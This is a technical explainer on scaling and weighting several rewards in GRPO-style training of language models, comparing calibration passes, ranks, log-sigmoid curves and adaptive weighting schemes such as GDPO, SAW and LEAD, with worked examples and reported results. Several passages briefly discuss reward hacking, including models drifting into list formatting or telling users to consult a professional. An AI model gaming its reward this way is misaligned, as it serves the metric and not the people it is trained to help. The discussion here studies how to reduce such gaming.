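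$$q(x,y) = \Pr\big[r(x,y') < r(x,y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[r(x,y') = r(x,y)\big], \qquad y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The average of $q$ over a policy's responses is therefore its *win rate* against the initial policy. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one percentage point of win rate on the first reward counts as much as four on the second. This is probably the easiest of these exchange rates to explain. Adding a constant to a reward has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts.

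If a reward has no ties, its ranks under the initial policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ranking therefore puts all such rewards in the same units and gives them the same standard deviation, 0.29, on every prompt.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. In the data set, clarity scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 become ranks of 0.125, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.875, and so would scores of 3, 3.01, 3.01 and 50. This is useful if the 50 is a mistake by the reward model, but it is a serious problem if the reward measures harm and the lowest-ranked response is far more dangerous than the one above it. A policy that already beats every response from the initial policy also gets no more reward for improving further.

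Ranks work less well for yes-or-no rewards, where most comparisons are ties. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, count a tie as a full win, which makes a surprising difference. Suppose every problem has the same success rate. After each kind of rescaling, a success is worth this much more than a failure:

| Success rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Rank, ties count half | Rank, ties count fully |
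|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Dividing by the mean heavily favours rare successes. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same boost to a requirement the policy almost always meets as to one it almost never meets. If ranks are used instead, counting ties as half only halves the original reward, and counting them fully gives a rare success almost no weight. A developer who mixes correctness with a learned score shouldn't apply ranks to both without checking the effect of ties.

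Matrenok and colleagues designed their method for rewards that are close to continuous, such as the share of test cases a program passes, and treat rewards with few possible values separately. Their reason for using ranks is also different. A few very high scores can dominate $Z$, the normalising constant of the optimum under a KL penalty, which averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. They calculate that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$ it would take roughly $10^{40}$ samples to estimate it reasonably well. For evenly spread ranks it is a simple integral:

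$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

They can therefore fit the optimal policy directly, one response at a time. On LeetCode programming problems, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average test pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%. The main experiments in both papers optimise one reward at a time, so they don't show how well ranks work for combining several rewards.

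### Which standard deviation?

In the first table, dividing both rewards by their standard deviations over all eight responses left clarity with less than a quarter of the spread of correctness. This happened because the reward model gave every response to the easy problem a much higher score than any response to the hard one. The variance of clarity splits into two parts:

$$12.75 = \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{within problems}} + \underbrace{12.25}_{\text{between problems}}.$$

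A group baseline subtracts each problem's mean reward, which removes the variance between problems. The divisor still includes that variance, so the clarity reward becomes far too small. For correctness, three-quarters of the variance is within problems, so the same division shrinks the reward only a little.

The standard deviation within a prompt avoids this. It is also useful for reward models because it doesn't change when an arbitrary constant is added to each prompt's scores. It seems the best default among the fixed divisors for mixing learned scores under GRPO. A yes-or-no reward whose success rate is close to 0 or 1 may be safer left on its natural 0-to-1 scale.

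Measuring how much a reward varies within a prompt requires at least two responses to that prompt. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores of two independent responses, $(a-b)^2/2$ has an expected value equal to the variance for that prompt. Averaging this over many prompts and taking the square root gives the divisor. With $G$ responses per prompt, the usual formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$, gives $(G-1)/G$ times the true variance on average. This factor is the same for every reward, so it cancels in the ratio of their divisors.

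A fixed divisor for each reward reflects only its spread on an average prompt. A correctness reward can vary widely between responses for half of the problems and not at all for the others, but every problem gets the same divisor.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the initial policy solves 1% of the problems and the calibration pass uses 512 responses. It will find about 5 successes. If the responses are independent, the standard error of the measured success rate is

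$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{512}} \approx 0.0044,$$

or 44% of the rate itself. One pass might find three successes and another eight. Dividing by the mean would then give scale factors of 171 and 64, where the correct one is 100. The standard deviation is less sensitive, because for rare successes it grows only with the square root of the success rate. Its scale factors would be 13.1 and 8.1, where the correct one is 10.0. About one pass in 170 would find no successes, and neither method would then work. Reducing the error in the success rate to 10% would take about 9,900 responses.

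Repeated responses to the same problem can make this worse. In an extreme case, the policy would always solve 1% of the problems and never solve the rest. Four responses to each of 128 problems would contain no more information than one response to each, and the relative error in the success rate would be 88%. The standard deviation over all responses would be about 0.1, but every response to a given problem would get the same correctness reward, so correctness wouldn't contribute to the advantage at any weight.

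Ranks need the most samples, because each prompt has its own distribution. With 64 reference responses, a rank near the middle has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. For 10,000 training prompts, that means generating and scoring 640,000 responses before training starts. Generating fewer would save compute, but Matrenok and colleagues found that generating more reference responses improved the trained model.

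### History: normalisation in early RLHF

Researchers were rescaling rewards with a calibration pass well before GRPO, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. They normalised the reward model's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the initial model, to keep the scale consistent. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, each time with a new random output layer, so without normalisation the scale could have changed each time.

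Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces this work and explains how the code did it. The code multiplies each score by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$. It samples responses from the initial model, measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and sets

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

For the clarity scores above, $g$ would be 0.28 and $b$ would be −0.14. The procedure runs before and after each time the reward model is trained. It uses the standard deviation over all prompts, but with only one learned reward, that choice affects only how the reward is balanced against the KL penalty.

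Because the scale was fixed, the reward of −1 for a continuation without a full stop in the right place was always one standard deviation below the initial model's average.

OpenAI then dropped the rescaling. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) only shifts the scores so that human-written reference summaries average 0. A positive score means the summary is better than a typical human one, but the size of a point still depends on the reward model.

 

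According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), earlier work normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt, to reduce their variance. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) standardises rewards with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so the scale changes during training.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the 2020 summarisation work and also adjusted only the zero point. They gave a reward of −1 to any summary that didn't end properly. Without a fixed scale, it's hard to say how severe that penalty is. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the model before RL scored −3.42, so an unfinished one would have received a higher reward. They also tried dividing rewards by their standard deviation in each minibatch, and found that the trained models wrote shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often.

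Hugging Face's current training library also computes its statistics from the latest rollouts. Its group and batch divisors for GRPO both apply to the total reward, so they can't correct a difference in scale between two rewards within that total. A developer who wants fixed scale factors can measure them separately and multiply the weights by them.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

All the divisors above leave a reward linear, so an improvement in a response that is already excellent counts as much as the same improvement in a poor one. Wang and colleagues use a curve instead:

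$$u(x,y) = \log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a response that would be good enough for that prompt.

The formula follows from defining a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good is $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $u = \log p$, the factor $e^{u/\beta}$ in the optimal policy under a KL penalty becomes $p^{1/\beta}$, so the policy favors responses that are more likely to be good. With several rewards, adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the judgments are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect.

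The slope of the curve is $1-p$, the probability that the response is not good. It is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 three points above it. A reward therefore loses most of its influence once a response scores well above the reference.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses. The first has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and the second has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Both responses have the same total raw score. The transformed scores favour the first by a factor of about 1.8 (with $\beta = 1$), because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

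They tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was a high percentile of the initial policy's scores, estimated from 64 sampled responses per prompt. They compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums of raw scores, and counted a response as a win if it beat the initial policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every level of KL divergence, and its advantage was largest far from the initial policy. Models trained on the transformed sum also relied less on tricks such as formatting every answer as a list or telling the user to consult a professional.

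In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, and applying the curve with the same reference for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. The curve therefore needs a separate reference for each prompt.

The method has no mixture weights, so a developer who wants more emphasis on one property raises its reference value, which makes the reward take longer to level off. The method depends on the scores being log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Dividing them by their standard deviation first would change how sharply the curve bends. In practice the log-odds are only approximate, and Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' predicted probabilities didn't match people's choices very well.

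### Later tests of curved rewards

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a similar curve from economics. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, doubling scores below zero and replacing each score $r$ above zero with $\log(1+r)$. An automatic judge preferred the resulting 2-billion-parameter model to one trained on a plain sum of the rewards in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, excluding ties.

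Removing the logarithm changed these results only slightly, so the levelling-off mattered less than the doubled penalty. The researchers tested the plain sum only with equal weights, so a larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations of a single reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the model before RL, after adjusting for length:

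| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average sigmoid of the difference from reference responses | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid did far better than the raw score but still left the model slightly worse than before RL. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have both an upper and a lower limit, as the plain sigmoid does. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit.

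The success of scaling by the minimum and maximum suggests that part of the benefit of these transformations may come from the overall size of the reward. Dividing by the range and dividing by the standard deviation are both linear, but the range is usually several times larger, so the rewards come out smaller and the KL penalty counts for more. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

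Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to PPO's critic, the network trained to predict future rewards, which learns poorly when rewards are very large. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

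## What happens to fixed scales when the policy changes?

Gupta and Gupta concede that fixed scales may become miscalibrated, because a calibration pass measures the initial policy and training then changes it. A reward's mean, its spread and its correlation with the other rewards can each drift without the others. Judging a reward's influence by its mean can even lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by its spread.

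### When the mean and the spread disagree

In the Zebra experiment, the initial policy solved 27.9% of the puzzles. With equal weights, and each reward divided by its initial mean, solving and order each supply half of the average reward. Now suppose that training raises the solve rate while the order reward stays where it was. The figures below are a calculation, not a measurement, and they assume that all puzzles are equally hard:

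| Solve rate | Solve term's share of the average reward | Solve term's spread (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 27.9% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 64% | 1.11 |
| 72.1% | 72% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 78% | 0.22 |

At a solve rate of 90%, the solve term has less influence than before, even though it supplies about three-quarters of the average reward. GRPO subtracts the mean, so a term's influence depends on its spread, and the solve term's spread has fallen by a third. If we use the earlier rough estimate of the order reward's spread, the order term's correlation with the advantage rises from 0.15 to 0.22, while its share of the average reward falls from 50% to 24%.

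Under fixed scales, how a reward's influence changes also depends on its initial success rate. A reward that starts at a success rate of 2% has a standard deviation of 0.14, which grows to 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time. Its influence therefore grows by a factor of 3.6 before it starts to decline.

A developer who recalibrates when the solve rate reaches 90% still has to choose a statistic. Dividing by the current mean would cut the coefficient on solving to 31% of its original value, while dividing by the current standard deviation would raise it by 50%.

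Recalibration would make no difference in groups where every rollout gets the same solve reward, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the order reward's coefficient. About 7% of groups would be tied in this way at the start, rising to 43% at a solve rate of 90%, where nearly all the tied groups would be ones in which every rollout succeeds.

### When the correlation changes

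Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.1, and both have a spread of 0.5. If correct responses tend to be short, and the two rewards have a correlation of +0.3, brevity's correlation with the advantage is 0.41. It falls to 0.12 if the rewards become uncorrelated, and to −0.18 if the correlation between them reaches −0.3. In the last case, the update favours longer responses on balance.

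The means, spreads and weights have not changed in this example, so repeating the calibration pass would give the same scale factors. The developer would have to measure the covariance between the rewards to notice the change.

A shift like this is plausible in practice. In one of Wei and colleagues' mathematics training runs, 47% of responses in the first ten updates reached the 4,000-token limit, but only 5% did about 450 updates later. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so shorter responses were probably more likely to be correct at the start. That link would have weakened as fewer responses were cut off.

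### Drift in real training runs

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to call software tools, with an equally weighted sum of two rewards. The format reward is 1 or 0, and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 depending on how well the tool names and parameters match a reference answer. The correctness reward rose steeply and levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero until then, and then climbed.

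In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a model to identify types of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in images. They report that their rewards converged at different speeds and levelled off at different values, and that the format reward can saturate early. Developers can't assume that it always will, however.

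A saturated format reward can dilute the accuracy reward only through its remaining variation, however high its mean is. Zhu and colleagues confuse the mean with the spread when they argue that such a reward dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward.

Their experiments also show that a quantity can drift even when it isn't rewarded. When they trained with only format and classification rewards, responses quickly became shorter on every dataset. A reward for short responses that seemed hard to earn in a calibration pass could have become easy to earn, even if it had contributed nothing to training.

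*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average rewards before and after training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. The correctness reward was 0 or 1, and the length reward fell from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. The initial policy averaged 0.327 for correctness and 0.419 for length. After training with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group, the averages were 0.448 and 0.997.

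If someone had divided both rewards by their initial means and weighted them equally, length's share of the average reward would have risen from 50% to 63%. But the length reward lies between 0 and 1, so with a mean of 0.997 its standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.997 \times 0.003} \approx 0.055$. Despite its larger share, length would have had almost no effect on which responses the update favoured, except in groups where correctness was tied.

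Correctness can also come to vary less within groups during training. In a run by Wei and colleagues with groups of eight rollouts, the share of groups with three to five correct rollouts, where correctness varies most, fell from 12% in the first 50 updates to 7% late in training. The share with at least six correct rose from 66% to 80%.

### Weights from relative variation

He and colleagues propose giving more weight to rewards that still vary a lot relative to their mean. At each update, their method, SAW, computes every reward's *coefficient of variation* over the whole batch and sets the weights in proportion:

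$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}.$$

The coefficient of variation is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, $\sigma/\mu$. For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate $p$, it equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the weight falls as the policy improves. If all prompts are equally hard, multiplying this weight by the reward's standard deviation gives $\sigma^2/\mu = 1-p$, so the reward's influence under GRPO is proportional to how often the policy fails to earn it.

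The following group of four rollouts, adapted from an example by He and colleagues, comes from a policy that has nearly mastered one reward and is just beginning to earn another. The last three columns give the advantages with fixed scales, with each reward divided by its current standard deviation, and with SAW, treating the four rollouts as the whole batch.

| Rollout | Nearly mastered | New | Fixed scales | Current SD | SAW |
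|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.63 | 1.38 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.95 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.95 | −0.58 |

With fixed scales, rollout 1 gets no credit for being the only one to earn any of the new reward. Dividing by the current standard deviation helps a little but still ranks rollout 2 highest, while SAW ranks rollout 1 highest.

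He and colleagues treat the remaining variation in a nearly mastered reward as noise. That may be right if the scores come from an inconsistent judge model. But if rollout 1 really is worse in that respect, GRPO is following the designer's stated preference when it favors rollout 2, which has the higher total (1.00 against 0.98). SAW uses only the mean and the standard deviation, which can't distinguish these cases.

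SAW also doesn't replace the scale factor. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves its coefficient of variation, and therefore its weight, unchanged, but makes its contribution to the sum ten times as large. He and colleagues avoid this in their second version by applying the weights to separately normalised advantages. Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation. He and colleagues add 3 to the correctness reward before calculating the weights, because it can be negative. If correctness had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this would lower its coefficient of variation from 0.5 to 0.2. A format reward with a 90% success rate has a coefficient of variation of 0.33, so the shift would change which reward got more weight. They say the shift didn't affect the ordering in their experiments.

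They compared SAW with equal fixed weights on tool calling and on summarising Reddit posts:

| Task | Model size | GRPO | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, accuracy | 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, accuracy | 3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, score out of 20 | 1.5B | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

SAW did better in all six comparisons, but two of the four gains in tool calling were 0.2 points or less. The researchers evaluated each model four times and reported no repeated training runs. With 3,331 test cases, the sampling error for one model's accuracy is roughly 0.8 percentage points, although comparisons between models are more precise because they were tested on the same cases.

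In tool calling, SAW mainly sped up training. The format reward levelled off earlier with SAW, but with GDPO, the fixed-weight run reached final values similar to SAW's for both rewards. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step. A method that computes a separate gradient for each reward added 159% to 189% and had slightly lower overall accuracy than SAW in every comparison.

### Adding room for improvement

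A reward can vary a lot even when the policy has little left to gain from it. Wei and colleagues therefore multiply the coefficient of variation by the reward's *headroom*, the fraction of its range that lies above the current mean. Their method, LEAD, calculates

$$\Psi_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}\right)$$

and makes the target weights proportional to $\Psi_k$. To smooth out fluctuations, each update moves the weights only 5% of the way towards their targets. The weight on correctness also can't fall below 0.3. LEAD applies the weights after normalising the two rewards separately.

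The length reward in LEAD peaks at the average length of the policy's own correct responses to the same problem and falls for longer or shorter responses. The target length therefore changes during training, along with the weights. In one run, the average target fell from 2,628 to 1,830 tokens.

The weight on length started at 0.5, fell to 0.08 by step 50 and then stayed near 0.07. The formula gives a similar value for plausible late-training figures. With correctness at 0.78, its coefficient of variation is 0.53 and its headroom is 0.22. If the length reward, which runs from −1 to 1, has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its coefficient of variation is 0.12 and its headroom is 0.075, which gives length 7% of the total weight.

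Wei and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LEAD three times, using a different data order each time. Its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks averaged 52.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.91 points between runs. DRPO, which applies a fixed length penalty to correct responses, averaged 50.82% over three runs, but its responses were shorter (2,752 tokens against 3,589). In a single comparison at 7 billion parameters, LEAD scored 1.17 points higher than DRPO (95% interval −0.65 to 3.09), and both did worse than the model before RL. These comparisons test all of LEAD, including its changing length target, so they can't show how much the changing weights contributed.

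### Weights from headroom alone

Wang and colleagues leave out the coefficient of variation. They normalise each reward separately within its group, then multiply the designer's weight by a power of the headroom:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\mu_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ keeps the weights constant, and higher values of $\gamma$ reduce the weight on nearly saturated rewards more sharply. With $\gamma = 0.75$, raising the solve rate from 27.9% to 90% would reduce the weight on solving by a factor of 4.4.

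This can reverse the sign of a rollout's advantage. Take a rollout that is 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average for format and 1 below for correctness. With equal fixed weights, the update makes it more likely. If the policy has reached 95% of the maximum for format and 50% for correctness, the headrooms are 0.05 and 0.5. The advantage changes sign at

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(1.5/1)}{\ln(0.5/0.05)} \approx 0.18,$$

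and above this value the update makes the rollout less likely.

This method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, which came from three pairs of training runs with Qwen models, each tested on five mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was from 11.5% to 16.5% on AIME24. Each setting was run only once, so the 15 comparisons are far from independent. In 10 of them, this method also produced more responses over the length limit, though never more than 1.7%.

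Wang and colleagues repeated some runs with the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks and the standard deviation between runs:

| Training | Runs | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 3 | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 3 | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Headroom weights, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 2 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

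The 7.3-point gap between the headroom method and GDPO is large compared with the variation between runs, but the 2.5-point gap between the headroom method and SAW is not. The headroom method also used 76% more tokens than GDPO, so some of its advantage may come from putting less pressure on length. On the training task's own rewards, raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899, much as one would expect from lowering a fixed weight on length.

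The method requires each reward's range, and the top of that range may be out of reach. If a reward ranges from 0 to 1 but no policy could score above 0.7, the formula would always show at least 30% headroom and keep giving the reward weight, even when the policy could not improve on it any further.

### Would a better fixed weight do as well?

*SAW* compares changing weights with equal fixed ones, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* doesn't search over fixed weights either. Equal weights may just have been a poor choice for these tasks. Wei and colleagues did try several fixed ratios of correctness to length while keeping the rest of LEAD the same:

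| Weights (correctness : length) | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 52.74% | 4,013 |
| 2 : 1 | 52.16% | 3,586 |
| 1 : 1 | 51.46% | 5,177 |
| Changing | 53.36% | 3,714 |

Training with changing weights gave accuracy 0.62 points higher than the fixed 4:1 ratio, which is less than the standard deviation between LEAD's repeated runs. Compared with equal weights, accuracy was 1.90 points higher and responses were much shorter. So a good fixed ratio may provide most of the benefit of changing weights, although finding it takes several runs.

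Another experiment replaced LEAD's formula with a preset schedule that lowered the weight on length from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 50 updates and kept it there. The schedule was slightly more accurate than LEAD after 300 updates (53.97% against 53.53%) but less accurate after 450 (52.29% against 53.89%). Each method had one run. If changing the weight helps at all, much of the benefit may come from rewarding brevity heavily early in training and less later, which a simple schedule can do without measuring anything.

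### The case for leaving the scales fixed

Fixed scales keep the objective the same throughout training, so a developer can compare the total reward at step 100 with the total at step 500, or compare two runs that start from the same calibration. Recalibrating by the mean makes these comparisons meaningless, because each recalibration resets the average total to 1, however much the policy has improved.

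Recalibration also changes which policy is best. Write $J_k$ for the average of reward $k$, and suppose the developer divides by the current averages at every step. Ignoring GRPO's division, the update direction is

$$\sum_k w_k \frac{\nabla J_k}{J_k} = \nabla \sum_k w_k \log J_k.$$

This is the gradient of a weighted sum of logarithms, so training now maximises a weighted product of the averages instead of their weighted sum. The two objectives can rank policies differently. On the Zebra puzzles, for example, one policy might average 0.9 for solving and 0.365 for order, and another 0.7 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first policy is better on the original scales (a total of 2.11 against 1.94), but the second is better under continual recalibration (a product of 0.35 against 0.33).

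A developer might prefer the product, where a 10% improvement counts the same at any level. But choosing that objective openly would be clearer than arriving at it by recalibrating the scale factors. Recalibrating by the standard deviation generally has no fixed objective of this kind, because two policies with the same averages can have different spreads.

Fixed scales also let a saturated reward lose influence in groups where the other rewards vary. Dividing by the current standard deviation prevents this. If every response deserves the reward but the checking program wrongly rejects 1% of them, all the remaining variation in that reward is error. Replacing the standard deviation at a 27.9% success rate with the one at 99% would multiply the effect of those errors by 4.5.

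Wang and colleagues tested a more severe version by setting the length reward to zero for about 30% of responses, chosen regardless of length. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW and 2.1 under the headroom method with $\gamma = 0.75$, compared with uncorrupted runs. DVAO, which sets its weights from the rewards' variances, lost 10.2 points, almost its entire gain from RL. With 10% corruption, no method lost more than 0.4 points. Unreliable rewards can therefore do serious damage when the weights depend on variation, but at 30% corruption SAW and the headroom method lost less correctness than GDPO, which uses constant weights.

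Recalibration makes the most sense when the first measurement poorly predicted later rewards. If the initial policy earned a reward only 2% of the time, dividing by the mean would multiply that reward by 50. By the time the success rate reached 50%, a second reward with equal weight, scaled the same way, would supply about 4% of the average total if its own mean hadn't changed. The developer could stop there, choose new scales and treat the rest of training as a new run with a new objective.

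It remains unclear whether periodic recalibration gives better models than fixed scales. Gupta and Gupta kept their scales fixed, while *SAW*, LEAD and the headroom method change the weights at every update, in ways that also change the intended emphasis. A direct test would be to start several runs from the same model, keep the original scales in some, repeat the calibration pass every 100 updates in others, and compare the raw averages of each reward. The test should also include fixed-scale runs with several sets of weights, to check whether recalibration reaches combinations of rewards that a better initial choice of weights would miss.

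## Does normalising each reward at every update work better?

Instead of measuring the rewards once before training, a developer can rescale every reward at every update, using the rollouts that training generates anyway. The best-known method of this kind is GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which NVIDIA researchers introduced in *GDPO* in January 2026. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper the same year. It replaces GRPO's advantage with a calculation in three steps:

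1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardised reward by its mixture weight and add the results:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

3. Divide every $S_i$ by the standard deviation of all the sums in the batch, across all prompts.

Each weight has to be applied after standardisation, because step 1 would cancel a weight on the raw reward. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, four uncorrelated rewards with a weight of 1 each would give advantages twice as large as one reward. When the NVIDIA team left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

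### What summing first loses

The argument for GDPO starts with an example that has two 0-or-1 rewards, equal weights and two rollouts per prompt. On one prompt, the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On another prompt, the first rollout again earns neither but the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

| Totals | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
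|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. With the formula used so far, 0.71 would be 1.)

GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is twice as large on the second prompt, which cancels the larger gap. The NVIDIA team call this loss of distinctions *reward collapse*. GDPO standardises each reward separately, so the two differences add together.

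GRPO and GDPO rank the same rollout highest on each prompt, so GDPO only changes how much each prompt counts. That can matter a lot when every rollout in a group is correct, because GRPO then cancels the weight on length. GDPO keeps the weight because its final division uses the whole batch. With a weight of 0.01, the top rollout in the earlier group of four correct ones would get an advantage of 0.0126 before the batch step, instead of 1.26 under GRPO.

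*GDPO* also gives an example with three rollouts, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero, and the paper says that GDPO's are not. That claim is wrong when the weights are equal, because the second reward is one minus the first, so the standardised scores are opposites and sum to zero.

GDPO does separate equal totals when the rewards have different spreads:

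| Rollout | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

GDPO ranks the short wrong answer below the long correct ones. Most developers would want this ranking, but GDPO produces it only because wrong answers are rarer than long ones in this group. If two rollouts had been wrong and one too long, GDPO would have ranked the long correct answer last.

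*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that summing the rewards before normalising discards information about trade-offs, since the advantage then depends only on the total. But within a group, GDPO's advantage is also a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with coefficients $w_k/\sigma_k$, so it ignores different trade-offs. And a designer who gives two rewards equal weights has presumably decided that a gain in one makes up for an equal loss in the other. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that separate normalisation reduces the share of rollout pairs with nearly identical advantages. Adding random noise to the rewards would also reduce that share, so evidence that separate normalisation works better has to come from the trained models.

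### The equal-weight experiments

The NVIDIA team first trained Qwen models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Training ran for 100 steps, with 512 questions per step and four rollouts per question. The table gives averages over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
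| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The NVIDIA team attribute the 0% to instability, but these runs raised the correctness reward about as far as GDPO did. It seems more likely that the format reward had too little influence on training, because correctness has six times its range and can easily outweigh it. When correctness is tied within a group, ordinary GRPO still produces full-sized advantages from the format reward, but the version without the division doesn't.

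The second experiment used competition-level mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both were 0 or 1. The team trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, then tested them on five benchmarks, including the difficult AIME competition:

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks |
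|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% | 51.7% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 63.7% | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% | 70.9% |

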